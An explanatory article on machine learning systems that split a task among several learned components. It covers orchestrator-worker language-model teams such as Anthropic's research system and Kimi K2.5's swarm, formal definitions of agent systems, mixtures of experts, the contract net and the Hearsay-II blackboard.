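# Machine learning systems that divide a problem among several components

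## What counts as a system of cooperating components

A system of cooperating components is a computer system in which several learned parts each do some of the work on one task. A part is learned if its behaviour comes from training on data and not only from rules a programmer wrote. Each component has its own input, output and share of the task. Examples include the modules of a self-driving vehicle that recognise objects and choose a path, and several copies of a chatbot's underlying model that search the web in parallel and pool what they find. Researchers have worked on such systems since the 1970s, at first under the name distributed artificial intelligence. Since about 2023, much of the new work has concerned teams of language models.

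### A request and the agents that handle it

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such team, which runs behind the Research feature of the company's Claude product. Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 stock index, a request Anthropic used in its own tests. A lead agent receives the question and acts as the orchestrator, the component that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It works out a plan, saves it to a separate memory and creates workers, each of which carries out one part. The system usually starts three to five workers at once. In this example it starts three and assigns each a third of the companies. Each worker gets written instructions that give its objective, the format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its part.

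The three workers search at the same time. Each runs a query, evaluates the results, runs a better query and returns a list of names to the lead agent. The lead agent merges the lists and creates more workers if companies are missing. Once the material is sufficient, a citation agent finds the passage in the documents that supports each claim in the report, and then the user gets an answer.

Each of these agents runs on a language model, a program that takes text and calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. The program produces whole answers by adding one token and repeating the calculation. The text it works from is its context. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) defines the context window as the most text the model can process at one time. In Anthropic's research system, the window held 200,000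 tokens. Anything beyond that dropped out, so the lead agent saved its plan elsewhere.

A language model alone only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are programs such as a web search or a calculator. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context for the next step. Anthropic defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. Each turn of the loop uses tokens, so engineers give a system a token budget, which limits how much text it may process or generate for a task. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems typically used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

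Each of the three workers has its own context. A page that one worker has read does not appear in the other two contexts, and the lead agent receives only the condensed findings.

### The formal definition

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). The four elements do the following work:

- A is the set of agents. In the example it has five members: the orchestrator, three workers and the citation agent. A system with one member is a single-agent system, and a system with more is a multi-agent system.
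- E is the environment, which the agents share and act on. Here it consists of the web pages and files that the tools can reach.
- C is the communication topology, the pattern of which agents may send information to which others.
- Ω is the orchestration policy. It fixes how several outputs become one, whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

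An agent has its own reasoning policy Φ (usually a language model), set of possible actions (tool calls and their settings), internal memory M, and decision function π, which maps the agent's history to its next action. At step t the agent selects an action α_t = π(h_t), where h_t is the history of everything it has done and observed so far. The environment returns an observation o_t, and both the action and the observation are added to the history, h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (α_t, o_t). If the history becomes too long for the context window, the software shortens it. In Kim and colleagues' illustration, the history contains a search for "pandas" and the reply that five files were found; the language model processes both and outputs another tool call.

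The same loop runs whether a system has one agent or twenty, but when there are several, each agent builds up its own history, and information passes between them only as messages. Kim and colleagues distinguish four topologies. Independent agents send their outputs to an aggregator and nothing to one another. A centralised system connects every worker to an orchestrator, a decentralised system connects all agents directly, and a hybrid system connects every worker to an orchestrator and some workers to each other. The topology affects the amount of computation. If each agent may take k steps, a single agent needs on the order of k calls to the language model, n independent agents need nk, and an orchestrator that runs r rounds with n workers needs rnk.

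Anthropic's research system is centralised. Its workers cannot coordinate with one another, and the lead agent cannot redirect them while they search.

All of this assumes that the members of A can be counted. Kim and colleagues count them by "reasoning locus", so a system is a single agent if all its perception, planning and action run in one sequential loop controlled by one running instance of a language model. This rule works well for the research system but less well for some related systems.

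### Hard cases

Three tests help in counting a system's components. Parts have separate inputs if each uses information that the others lack. They make separate decisions if each decides something by itself, such as what to search for next or whether a shape in the road is a pedestrian. They have separate owners if different people or firms build them, run them and would be held responsible for them.

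| Case | Separate inputs? | Separate decisions? | Separate owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model criticises its own draft | Only if the review starts from a fresh context | Only if the review starts from a fresh context | No |
| A model calls a calculator | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| An ensemble averages predictions | Usually not | Yes, but no member reacts to another | Usually not |
| Expert sub-networks inside one model | In part | No | No |
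| A vehicle's perception and planning modules | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Copies of one model with different instructions | Only if each has its own context | Definitions differ | Usually not |

When a model writes a draft and is then told to look for faults in it, the draft and all the reasoning behind it are still in the context. Kim and colleagues count this as one agent. Course slides from UT Austin on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compare it with a review in a new context that contains only the changed code. In the old context, the model can still see its earlier choices, and agreeing with them is the easiest way to continue. According to the slides, a new context makes the review independent but doesn't make the model more capable. The model and its owner are the same in both arrangements, but the new review has its own running instance and history, so under Kim and colleagues'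 rule the writer and the reviewer count as two agents.

The calculator is a simpler case because it receives only a sum, without the conversation around it, and returns the only possible result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise classes a travel assistant that books through outside services as a single agent, because control and planning stay in one decision-making unit. The airline may well own the booking service, so a component that makes no decisions can still have a separate owner. However, a component called as a tool can also be an agent. Anthropic's lead agent creates its workers through tools, and each worker is another language model running in its own loop.

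In an ensemble, several models make a prediction about the same case, and a rule combines their predictions into one. For example, if three weather models put the chance of rain at 60, 70 and 80 per cent, averaging them gives 70 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether systems of this kind count as multi-agent when the components are agents. Kim and colleagues include agents that never exchange a message among their multi-agent designs, although elsewhere in the same paper they describe multi-agent systems as agents that communicate. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, object that many systems labelled "multi-agent" amount to a majority vote and are better described as ensembles. The weather models are components and not agents on either account, since they take no steps and use no tools.

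Some language models contain expert sub-networks, and a small gating network activates only a few of them for each token. For most purposes, such a model counts as one component. Different experts process different tokens, but each expert outputs a list of numbers that is useful only inside the next layer of the same network. No expert completes a part of the task that a person could check, and training normally adjusts all the experts together.

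A vehicle's perception module converts camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and its planning module converts that list into a path. The modules take different inputs and make different decisions. For example, the perception module can mistake a cyclist for a signpost while the planning module correctly plans a path around the supposed signpost. A supplier may have built the perception module and the carmaker the planning module. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the vehicle still has at most one agent, because perception, planning and action form a single loop. Their rule suits language models with tools, but the broader term "component" is necessary for systems like the vehicle, where the parts are distinct and neither is an agent under that rule.

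### Copies of one model

The hardest case, and a very common one, is when the components run on the same model. According to Anthropic's documentation, a general-purpose worker in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the conversation that created it, but has different instructions and context. Whether this makes two agents or one depends on the definition of an agent. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, defines an agent as a pair (ρ, φ), where ρ describes a role and φ contains the instructions for reasoning and response. The pair does not include the underlying model, so ten sets of instructions make ten agents even if a single model executes them.

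*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues for the opposite view. The paper calls a workflow homogeneous if all its agents share one language model b and differ only in their instructions, their tools and their place in the sequence. When agent i takes its turn at step t, the model draws a message from the distribution b(· | p_i, h_{t−1}), where p_i is that agent's instructions and h_{t−1} is the history so far. If one agent instead plays all the roles in a single conversation, with the instructions changed at each turn, it draws from the same distribution at every step, so by induction the complete transcripts have the same distribution too. The proof needs three conditions: tools must have the same effects given the same inputs, the choice of the next agent must depend only on the visible history and the tool outputs, and the model must generate text deterministically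 or with shared randomness.

The proof also assumes that every agent reads the whole history. Anthropic's workers do not, so the equivalence fails for them. The paper's own experiments show the effect. The researchers took workflows from AFlow, a program that designs them automatically, and ran each one both as separate calls and as one conversation. With Qwen-3 8B, a small model, the single conversation raised the average input from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens and the success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 86.8 to 90.5 per cent. With GPT-4o mini, it lowered the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, from 72.1 to 68.4. The two versions performed similarly on most of the other tests. These models are older and weaker than those now in use, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models would gain or lose. But the differences are consistent with the view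 that copies of one model are interchangeable with a single agent while they share a context and become separate components once each has its own.

The three tests give different results because inputs depend on how engineers route information, decisions on which parts have control, and ownership on contracts that don't appear in the software. If a carmaker buys the firm that supplies its perception module, two owners become one without any change to the code. If a programmer clears a model's context before a review, the inputs become separate, but the model and owner stay the same. Counting inputs is therefore useful for finding where information was lost, and counting owners for determining who must pay for an accident.

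### A common task or rival goals

The tuple S = (A, E, C, Ω) does not include the agents' goals. Two programs that haggle over a price and two that divide up a search both have an environment, a channel and a rule for stopping. Published definitions differ on whether agents must share a goal. *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) requires a shared goal, whereas *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) includes agents that compete and pursue their own goals.

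Systems of cooperating components do distributed problem solving, which *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) distinguishes from cooperation among machines that have different jobs and share a network. In distributed problem solving, the machines work on one task and have no other role, and the difficulty is making an effective team of machines whose goals do not conflict. On a shared network, cooperation is a compromise between potentially conflicting interests, and designers worry about access and protection.

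The boundary is hard to make exact. In 1994 Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, examined three possible criteria. The first is that the agents are benevolent, so that they take on work without payment or persuasion. The second is that they have common goals, but opponents can have these too. The players in a tournament all want it to take place but disagree about who should win, and both sides in a labour negotiation want a contract. The third is that the agents have a single designer, but it is unclear how much that designer must have specified, since a legislature that writes laws for all agents has designed something about each of them. Durfee and Rosenschein concluded that an observer cannot draw the boundary from behaviour alone, because agents with a common goal also get in each other's way. The observer has to look inside the agents or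 at the process that produced them.

A log of messages is limited evidence of whether components share a goal. Two workers that duplicate a search or send each other useless updates may share a goal completely. Durfee writes in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* that good joint work requires both coherence, the will to work together, and competence, the knowledge of how to do it. Coherence is less certain when components have different owners. For example, a traveller's agent and an airline's agent both work towards a booking but have opposite interests in the fare.

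### From distributed artificial intelligence to language-model teams

Durfee and Rosenschein recount that by the mid-1970s researchers were building programs modeled on cooperating specialists, including blackboard systems, in which the specialists read from and write to a common store. Computer networks then let researchers put the specialists on different machines. In June 1980, twenty-two people met for the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence. Davis's report on the workshop describes the field as concerned with problems for which a "single locus of computation" seems unsuitable. Kim and colleagues used a similar phrase forty-five years later.

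The standard example was a network of sensors that each covered a different area and together produced more data than one site could process. Computing used far fewer resources than communication, so the machines were supposed to spend most of their time working and little exchanging messages. Participants also hoped that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines would be easier than building one machine twenty times as large. Davis and Reid Smith presented the contract net, in which idle machines bid for tasks, and divided distributed problem solving into four phases: decomposing the problem, distributing the parts, solving them, and synthesizing an answer. The research system of 2025 goes through the same four phases.

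In the following years, some researchers dropped the assumption that agents do as they are told. They borrowed the idea of a self-interested agent from economics and game theory, and looked for rules under which agents that maximise their own benefit would still tell the truth or share resources fairly. "Multi-agent system" originally referred only to this work. By 1994, Durfee and Rosenschein were complaining that people applied the term to almost anything with interacting parts.

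La Malfa and colleagues renewed the complaint for language models. They date the term for multi-agent systems of language models to 2023 and find that much of the work since then takes little notice of the earlier field. Developers train most language models to answer users, not to deal with other agents, and then rely on prompts to assign roles and an orchestrator to coordinate the work. This is a strong objection to the name but a weaker one to the systems themselves, because Davis's definition required only distinct problem solvers working on one task, not agents that negotiate on their own behalf. Their criticism about timing is harder to dismiss. Since the 1990s, research on concurrent systems has dealt with agents that work at their own pace and receive data unpredictably, whereas most language-model teams run strictly in sequence or in parallel batches. Anthropic acknowledges this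 limitation in its own system, where the lead agent waits for each set of workers to finish, so one slow search can delay everything else.

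## How a problem is divided

Anthropic's lead agent can run three searches at once because no worker needs what another finds. In many tasks, however, some parts depend on others. Part B depends on part A if no component can do B properly without the result of A. These dependencies mainly determine how well several components can share a task.

### Dependencies between the parts

An analysis of a company is easy to divide. One worker can study the company's revenue, another its debts, a third its competitors and a fourth its lawsuits. If each study takes ten minutes and merging the results takes two, four workers running in parallel finish in twelve minutes, and a single worker takes forty-two.

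A crafting plan in the video game Minecraft is hard to divide among workers. To make a wooden pickaxe, a player cuts a log into four planks, turns two planks into sticks, and joins three planks to two sticks. A player with only one log can't finish, because only two planks remain after making the sticks. A worker that plans the last step therefore has to know what the earlier steps consumed. Three workers on this plan would take as long as one, plus the time they spend exchanging messages. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents beat single agents at financial analysis but did worse at crafting plans.

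The critical path of a task is the longest chain of parts in which each part needs the one before it. It sets the shortest possible time for the task, however many workers there are. The critical path is one study plus the merge in the company analysis, and the whole plan in the crafting example.

Most tasks lie between these two. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Its example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

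The mathematical version uses a matrix. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. This number is large if the two cubicles share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. When the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some chosen limit ε. Systems of this kind have two properties:

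- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once a room has settled, one thermometer describes it, and the readings from the separate cubicles add nothing.

Simon's result concerns systems with such a matrix, so for teams of agents it is only a guide to where a problem might be divided. Workers can go without contact during an assignment if their parts affect one another weakly, and a short summary is enough afterwards if the other parts need only an aggregate. In the company analysis, a large loan affects both the debts and the running costs, but the second worker needs only a single interest figure. The crafting plan is harder to divide because each step changes the exact stock that the next step uses.

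How many systems qualify depends on ε, and one part with strong links to all the others can spoil an otherwise clean division. Simon found such a part in the economy, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. A database that every part of a program reads and changes plays a similar role. Anthropic reported in 2025 that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research tasks did.

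A good division also lets someone check each part separately. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would have to go through half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it is set correctly, the average falls to 10 × 50 = 500 tries. Ten burglars could then take one dial each, and none would need more than a hundred tries. Without the clicks, dividing the dials would not help, because no burglar could tell whether their own dial was right.

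### Modules that a designer fixes in advance

In the simplest arrangement, a designer chooses the components before the system runs. The designer lists the jobs, looks for places where little information has to pass from one job to the next, and specifies an interface, the exact form that information takes. Engineers then train each component for its own job and connect the components.

In a self-driving vehicle, the perception module passes a list of objects to the planning module, and this list is the interface between them. One team can train the perception module on labelled images while another trains the planning module on simulated roads, and each can test its module alone. But the planning module receives only the information that the list has fields for. If there is no field for where a pedestrian is looking, the planning module can't use that information, even when the camera image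 shows it clearly.

Dividing a problem into predefined parts also works for language models. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a programming tutorial, recommends this when the subtasks are predictable. A shop that wants one technical and one conversational text for every product can write two sets of instructions once and run both for each product, without a planning step.

Fixed modules suit problems that recur in the same form. They are a poor choice if the parts change from case to case or the designer doesn't know where the natural boundaries are.

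### Divisions that training produces

A single neural network that learns several subtasks often learns slowly, because changes that improve it on one subtask make it worse at another. If the subtasks are known in advance, a designer can give each its own network. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) showed how training could also find the subtasks. The system has several expert networks and a gating network, which gives each expert a weight for each input.

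The output of the system for an input x is

y = Σ_i g_i(x) f_i(x),

where f_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight. The gating network first calculates a score s_i(x) for each expert, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

g_i(x) = exp(s_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)).

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. Suppose a system estimates the length of car journeys, and its three experts have begun to specialise in motorways, towns and mountain roads. For one journey their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the experts estimate 10, 20 and 40 minutes, the system's estimate is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 40, or about 15.1 minutes.

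Jacobs and colleagues decided against training the system to reduce the squared error (d − y)² between the correct answer d and the blended output y, because this makes the experts depend on one another. Each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, so many experts contribute to every case. If the journey takes 15 minutes, for example, the error of the blend is close to zero even though the experts are wrong by 5, 5 and 25 minutes.

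They instead calculated each expert's error separately and took the weighted average, Σ_i g_i (d − f_i)². In the example this is 0.665 × 25 + 0.245 × 25 + 0.090 × 625, or about 79. Every expert now has to produce the whole answer. Training raises the weight of experts whose error is below the average and lowers the weight of those above it, so the mountain expert loses weight for this journey and the other two gain it. Over many cases, the system tends to settle on one expert for each case.

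When experts have equal weights, training on the weighted average changes the worse ones faster. Jacobs and colleagues therefore replaced it with the error −log Σ_i g_i exp(−½(d − f_i)²), which worked better. This error multiplies each expert's correction by how well that expert fits compared with the others. Suppose two experts start with equal weights and miss the answer by 2 and 3. The weighted average corrects them in the ratio 2 to 3. With the new error, the multipliers are about 0.92 and 0.08, so the corrections become 1.85 and 0.23. The better expert then changes faster and begins to specialise early.

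Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. They represented each recording by the two main resonant frequencies of the voice. Some experts learned to separate one pair of similar vowels and the rest learned to separate the other pair, although the researchers had not specified the pairs. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. All classified 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, so dividing this small problem made learning faster but did not affect accuracy.

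Training may not divide a problem the way a person would. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton found that the type of division depended strongly on the information the gating network received. In the journey example, a gate that receives only the time of day cannot learn to separate motorways from mountain roads.

In every run of the vowel experiment, all but two or three experts ended with weights of practically zero. This did no harm because the problem needed only two or three, but in a large language model, unused experts would be a serious waste. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1.04 trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters. The model has 384 experts and activates eight for each token, so it uses only 32 billion parameters at a time. If the gate always selected the same eight, the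 other 376 would take up memory without contributing anything.

When the gate starts sending most tokens to a few experts, the imbalance reinforces itself. Training corrects each expert in proportion to the weight the gate gives it, so an expert that gets a few more tokens at the start improves faster, and the gate then sends it more. The neglected experts hardly change and stay bad. The imbalance also slows the hardware, because engineers usually spread the experts over many chips, and if most tokens go to one chip, the rest have to wait for it.

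Load balancing counters both problems. A common method adds to the training error a penalty proportional to N Σ_i F_i P_i, where N is the number of experts, F_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives and P_i is its average weight. With four experts and an even split, this expression equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the weight, it equals 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. The penalty has to stay small because forcing a perfectly even split would send some tokens to experts that handle them badly.

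### Components that bid for tasks

In a mixture of experts, the gate and the experts learn together. Separate machines that join and leave a network cannot be trained together this way, and there may be no machine that has a record of what the others can do. Reid Smith's contract net, which he described in full in 1980, instead lets machines bid for work. The machine offering a task is the manager, and the machine that takes it on is the contractor.

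1. The manager announces the task to the other machines. The announcement contains a short description, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid must include and a deadline.
2. Machines with free capacity compare the announcements they have received and bid for the tasks that suit them best.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the task.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result. If the task is too large, it splits the task and announces the parts, and so becomes a manager itself.

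Suppose one machine in a sensor network, the manager, needs to track a vehicle in the north of an area. It announces the task and asks each bidder for its position and sensor type. Three machines in the north reply, and the manager chooses the closest one with a working microphone. The manager doesn't need a list of sensors beforehand, so a newly added sensor could also bid.

In a network of n machines, bidding on one task can require n − 1 announcements and as many bids before work begins, which is too many messages for a task that takes a fraction of a second. The manager also assigns each task without information about later ones, so it may give a minor task to the best machine just before an important one appears. Bidding covers only the second of Davis's four phases, distributing the parts, because the manager must split the problem before it can announce any tasks.

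The method also relies on accurate bids. A sensor can report its position exactly, but a language model can only estimate how well it will do a task, so a manager would be safer relying on its past results. When components have different owners, those owners may also have a reason to exaggerate, which is why later researchers turned to economics for rules that reward honest bids.

### An orchestrator that divides the task at run time

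Language models made it practical to leave the division of the problem to a component too. An orchestrator reads the task, lists its parts and creates a worker for each. This method suits tasks whose parts nobody can predict. Anthropic's tutorial shows the smallest version, a short program that calls a language model once for the plan and once for each worker. Each worker receives the original task, the name of its part and a description of what to write.

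The tutorial's example asks for a description of an environmentally friendly water bottle. The orchestrator chose three approaches, one technical, one emotional and one practical, and a different worker wrote each text. Two of the texts described a stainless-steel bottle, but the third described one made from recycled ocean plastic. The program contained a list of the bottle's features, including "plastic-free", but the instructions to the orchestrator and the workers left it out, so each worker made up the missing details separately. The program also had no step for combining the texts, where a comparison might have exposed the contradiction.

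In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent first judges how complex the question is and decides how many workers to use. It then merges the workers' findings and can create more workers for another round.

Early versions of Anthropic's system divided the work badly. The lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", which the workers interpreted differently. One worker investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025, so the work of one was largely wasted. Nothing ensured that the three results together covered what the user wanted to know. The lead agent also misjudged how much work a question required, and sometimes created fifty workers for a simple one. Anthropic responded mainly by rewriting the instructions given to the agents.

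In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test of research questions. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 40 to 76 points would count as 90 per cent. On one question, about company board members, the single agent searched one company after another and failed to find the answer.

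The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, since a single agent typically used about four times as many as a chat and a team about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it accounted for 95 per cent. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. This suggests that the 90.2 per cent reflects both the larger token budget and the division of work, so a single agent with the same budget would have been a fairer comparison. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did, so a better model can matter more than a larger budget. All these models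 have since been superseded.

Running several workers at once, and letting each use several tools at once, cut the time spent on complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

### Orchestrators that learn to divide

Anthropic's engineers improved the division of work by observing failures and changing the instructions. *Kimi K2.5* describes in detail how Moonshot tried to make the orchestrator learn from its own results through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

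The orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 has tools for creating workers and giving them tasks, so it chooses whether and how to divide a task as it chooses its other actions. The workers are earlier versions of the model and stay fixed during training. Moonshot kept them fixed because training everything together would make credit assignment difficult, since the final answer doesn't show how well each worker did, and could also make training unstable. With fixed workers, the orchestrator can treat their reports as observations, much like the results of a web search. Moonshot began with small workers to save computing power and later switched to larger ones.

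The reward for an attempt y at task x has three parts:

r(x, y) = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. On its own, this score left the orchestrator prone to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which it does everything itself without testing whether workers would help. To prevent this, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating workers. But it can collect that reward by creating many workers with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that workers complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only the quality of the result counted.

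Moonshot also limited the length of an attempt, using a measure based on the critical path. The attempt consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator takes some steps and may start a group of workers. The measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest worker in the group:

CriticalSteps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t)).

If the orchestrator takes one step and three workers take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps, the orchestrator's one plus the slowest worker's 30. Splitting the workers' 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18 would reduce the count to 19. Adding a worker that takes five steps leaves the count unchanged, whether or not that worker does anything useful. The measure favours an even division that finishes quickly, but it does not count the extra tokens that additional workers use.

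The training tasks, such as searches across many sources, long documents and bulk downloads, were hard for a single agent to finish within the step limit. The task instructions never told the orchestrator to work in parallel. During training, both its accuracy and the number of workers it ran at once increased. The announcement on Kimi's website gives upper limits of 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls per task.

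Moonshot compared this "agent swarm" with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three tests. One of them, WideSearch, requires a system to collect large sets of facts. Its score combines the share of the correct items that the system finds with the share of the system's items that are correct.

| Test | Single agent | Single agent that discards old history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
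| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The technical report presents the 17.8-point difference on BrowseComp as the gain from the swarm. But a single agent that discards its accumulated history when its context window is full scores 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Much of the benefit of dividing this task therefore seems to come from keeping each context short, and a single agent can get much of that benefit without workers. The WideSearch comparison may have the same weakness, since according to Kimi the single agent couldn't discard its history there and failed every task that exceeded its context window. The in-house test contains tasks that Moonshot designed to reward parallel work.

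The results for speed are better. The swarm reached the same score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose. However, the announcement also presents these factors as reductions in critical steps, and steps vary in length, so the saving in minutes may differ.

*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and measured the gain in speed by dividing the time their workers' tasks would have taken one after another by the actual time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but gained no more speed than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Running many workers at once saves little time if they repeat one another's work or wait for a slow one.

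None of these comparisons shows how much the training itself contributed, because none tests the trained orchestrator against the same model with good written instructions. Outsiders cannot easily find this out. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one public industrial source, *Kimi K2.5*, that explicitly discloses training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, and it judges the published details insufficient to reproduce the work. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026).

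### What a good assignment contains

However an orchestrator arrives at its division, a worker usually knows only what its assignment and its tools provide. The failures of Anthropic's early system and of the water-bottle example suggest adding two things to the instructions that its lead agent already writes: the facts that all workers must share and a rule for stopping. For one of the workers on the semiconductor shortage, the assignment might look like this:

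| Element | Example | Likely failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Explain why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021 | The worker answers a different question |
| Boundaries | Leave out the supply chains of 2025, which another worker has | Two workers do the same search |
| Inputs | The user's full question, and the definition of "shortage" that all workers use | Workers fill gaps with conflicting assumptions |
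| Output format | Up to five causes, each with a date and a source | The orchestrator cannot compare or merge the results |
| When to stop | After two independent sources for each cause, or fifteen tool calls | The worker searches for something that does not exist |

The rule for when to stop searching needs both a test of whether the material is sufficient and a limit on effort. Anthropic's early agents kept searching when they already had enough material, which the test would prevent. They also searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, which only the limit can stop. Anthropic put rough limits into the lead agent's instructions: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with ten to fifteen calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

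Boundaries are harder to write, because the orchestrator has to set them before any worker has looked at the material. A worker's report may be the first evidence that the shortage of car chips had its own causes. In Anthropic's system, workers therefore begin with short, broad queries and narrow them later, and the lead agent can divide the question again after each round. In the second round, it can assign one worker to car chips alone.

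## How components share information

An orchestrator can divide a question again after the first round only because it receives the workers' reports. Components can share information by sending each other messages, handing over the whole history of the work, writing to a common store, or transferring the numbers that a model calculates internally. These methods differ in what information they lose and what resources they use.

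### Messages and full histories

When a worker summarizes its findings in a message to the lead agent, it has to judge what matters without seeing what the other workers have found. Suppose one worker studies a company's debts and reports a large loan at 4 per cent interest, but leaves out a clause that lets the bank demand immediate repayment if revenue falls by 10 per cent. Another worker reports that revenue fell by 12 per cent. Both reports are correct, but the lead agent cannot tell from them that the company may have to repay the loan at once.

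Handing over the full history avoids this problem. When a customer-service agent transfers a conversation to an agent that handles refunds, the software can pass on every message, tool call and result, so the second agent can look up details that seemed unimportant to the first. However, later agents have more to read. If five agents work in turn and each adds 2,000 tokens, the fifth has to read 8,000 tokens, and the four handovers total 20,000. Later agents also receive the mistakes and failed attempts of earlier ones.

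In many systems, components share only part of their information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests a team in which each agent receives the original question, the full plan and the results of all earlier steps, but not the reasoning behind those results.

### The blackboard in Hearsay-II

Components that use a shared workspace, or blackboard, communicate through it instead of addressing each other directly. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie-Mellon University, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues described in 1980 in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. The program answered spoken questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90 per cent of the test sentences correctly.

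Speech is ambiguous at every level. If a listener cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", the phrase "till Bob rings" has four possible readings. If each module passed only its single best answer to the next, the word module would have to choose between "till" and "tell" before any grammar module had processed the sentence. Hearsay-II could keep both words and choose between them using later evidence.

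The system had three main parts:

- The knowledge sources were the components. One divided the sound into segments, and others proposed syllables, words and phrases. Each consisted of a condition, which described when it could contribute, and an action. Some had learned from data. For example, the syllable program got its rules and their probabilities from recordings that people had segmented by hand.
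- The blackboard was the common store. It had a level for each kind of unit, from sound segments up to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis with a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100.
- The scheduler decided which program ran next. It estimated how useful each waiting action would be from the hypotheses that had triggered it, the changes it would probably make and the state of the blackboard.

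Erman and colleagues follow the system through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which lasted 2.25 seconds. Each cycle of operation went as follows:

1. The scheduler calculated a priority for every waiting program and ran the one with the highest.
2. If this was a condition program, it searched the blackboard for the situation its knowledge source needed. If it found one, it put the matching action program in the queue. The word program needed a new syllable, so a new syllable brought its action into the queue.
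3. If the scheduler had instead chosen an action program, that program changed the blackboard. The word program looked up each syllable in a dictionary and wrote down the words that could contain it, typically about 50 of the 1,011.
4. After such a change, a monitor put the condition programs of all the knowledge sources that it might concern in the queue, and the next cycle began.

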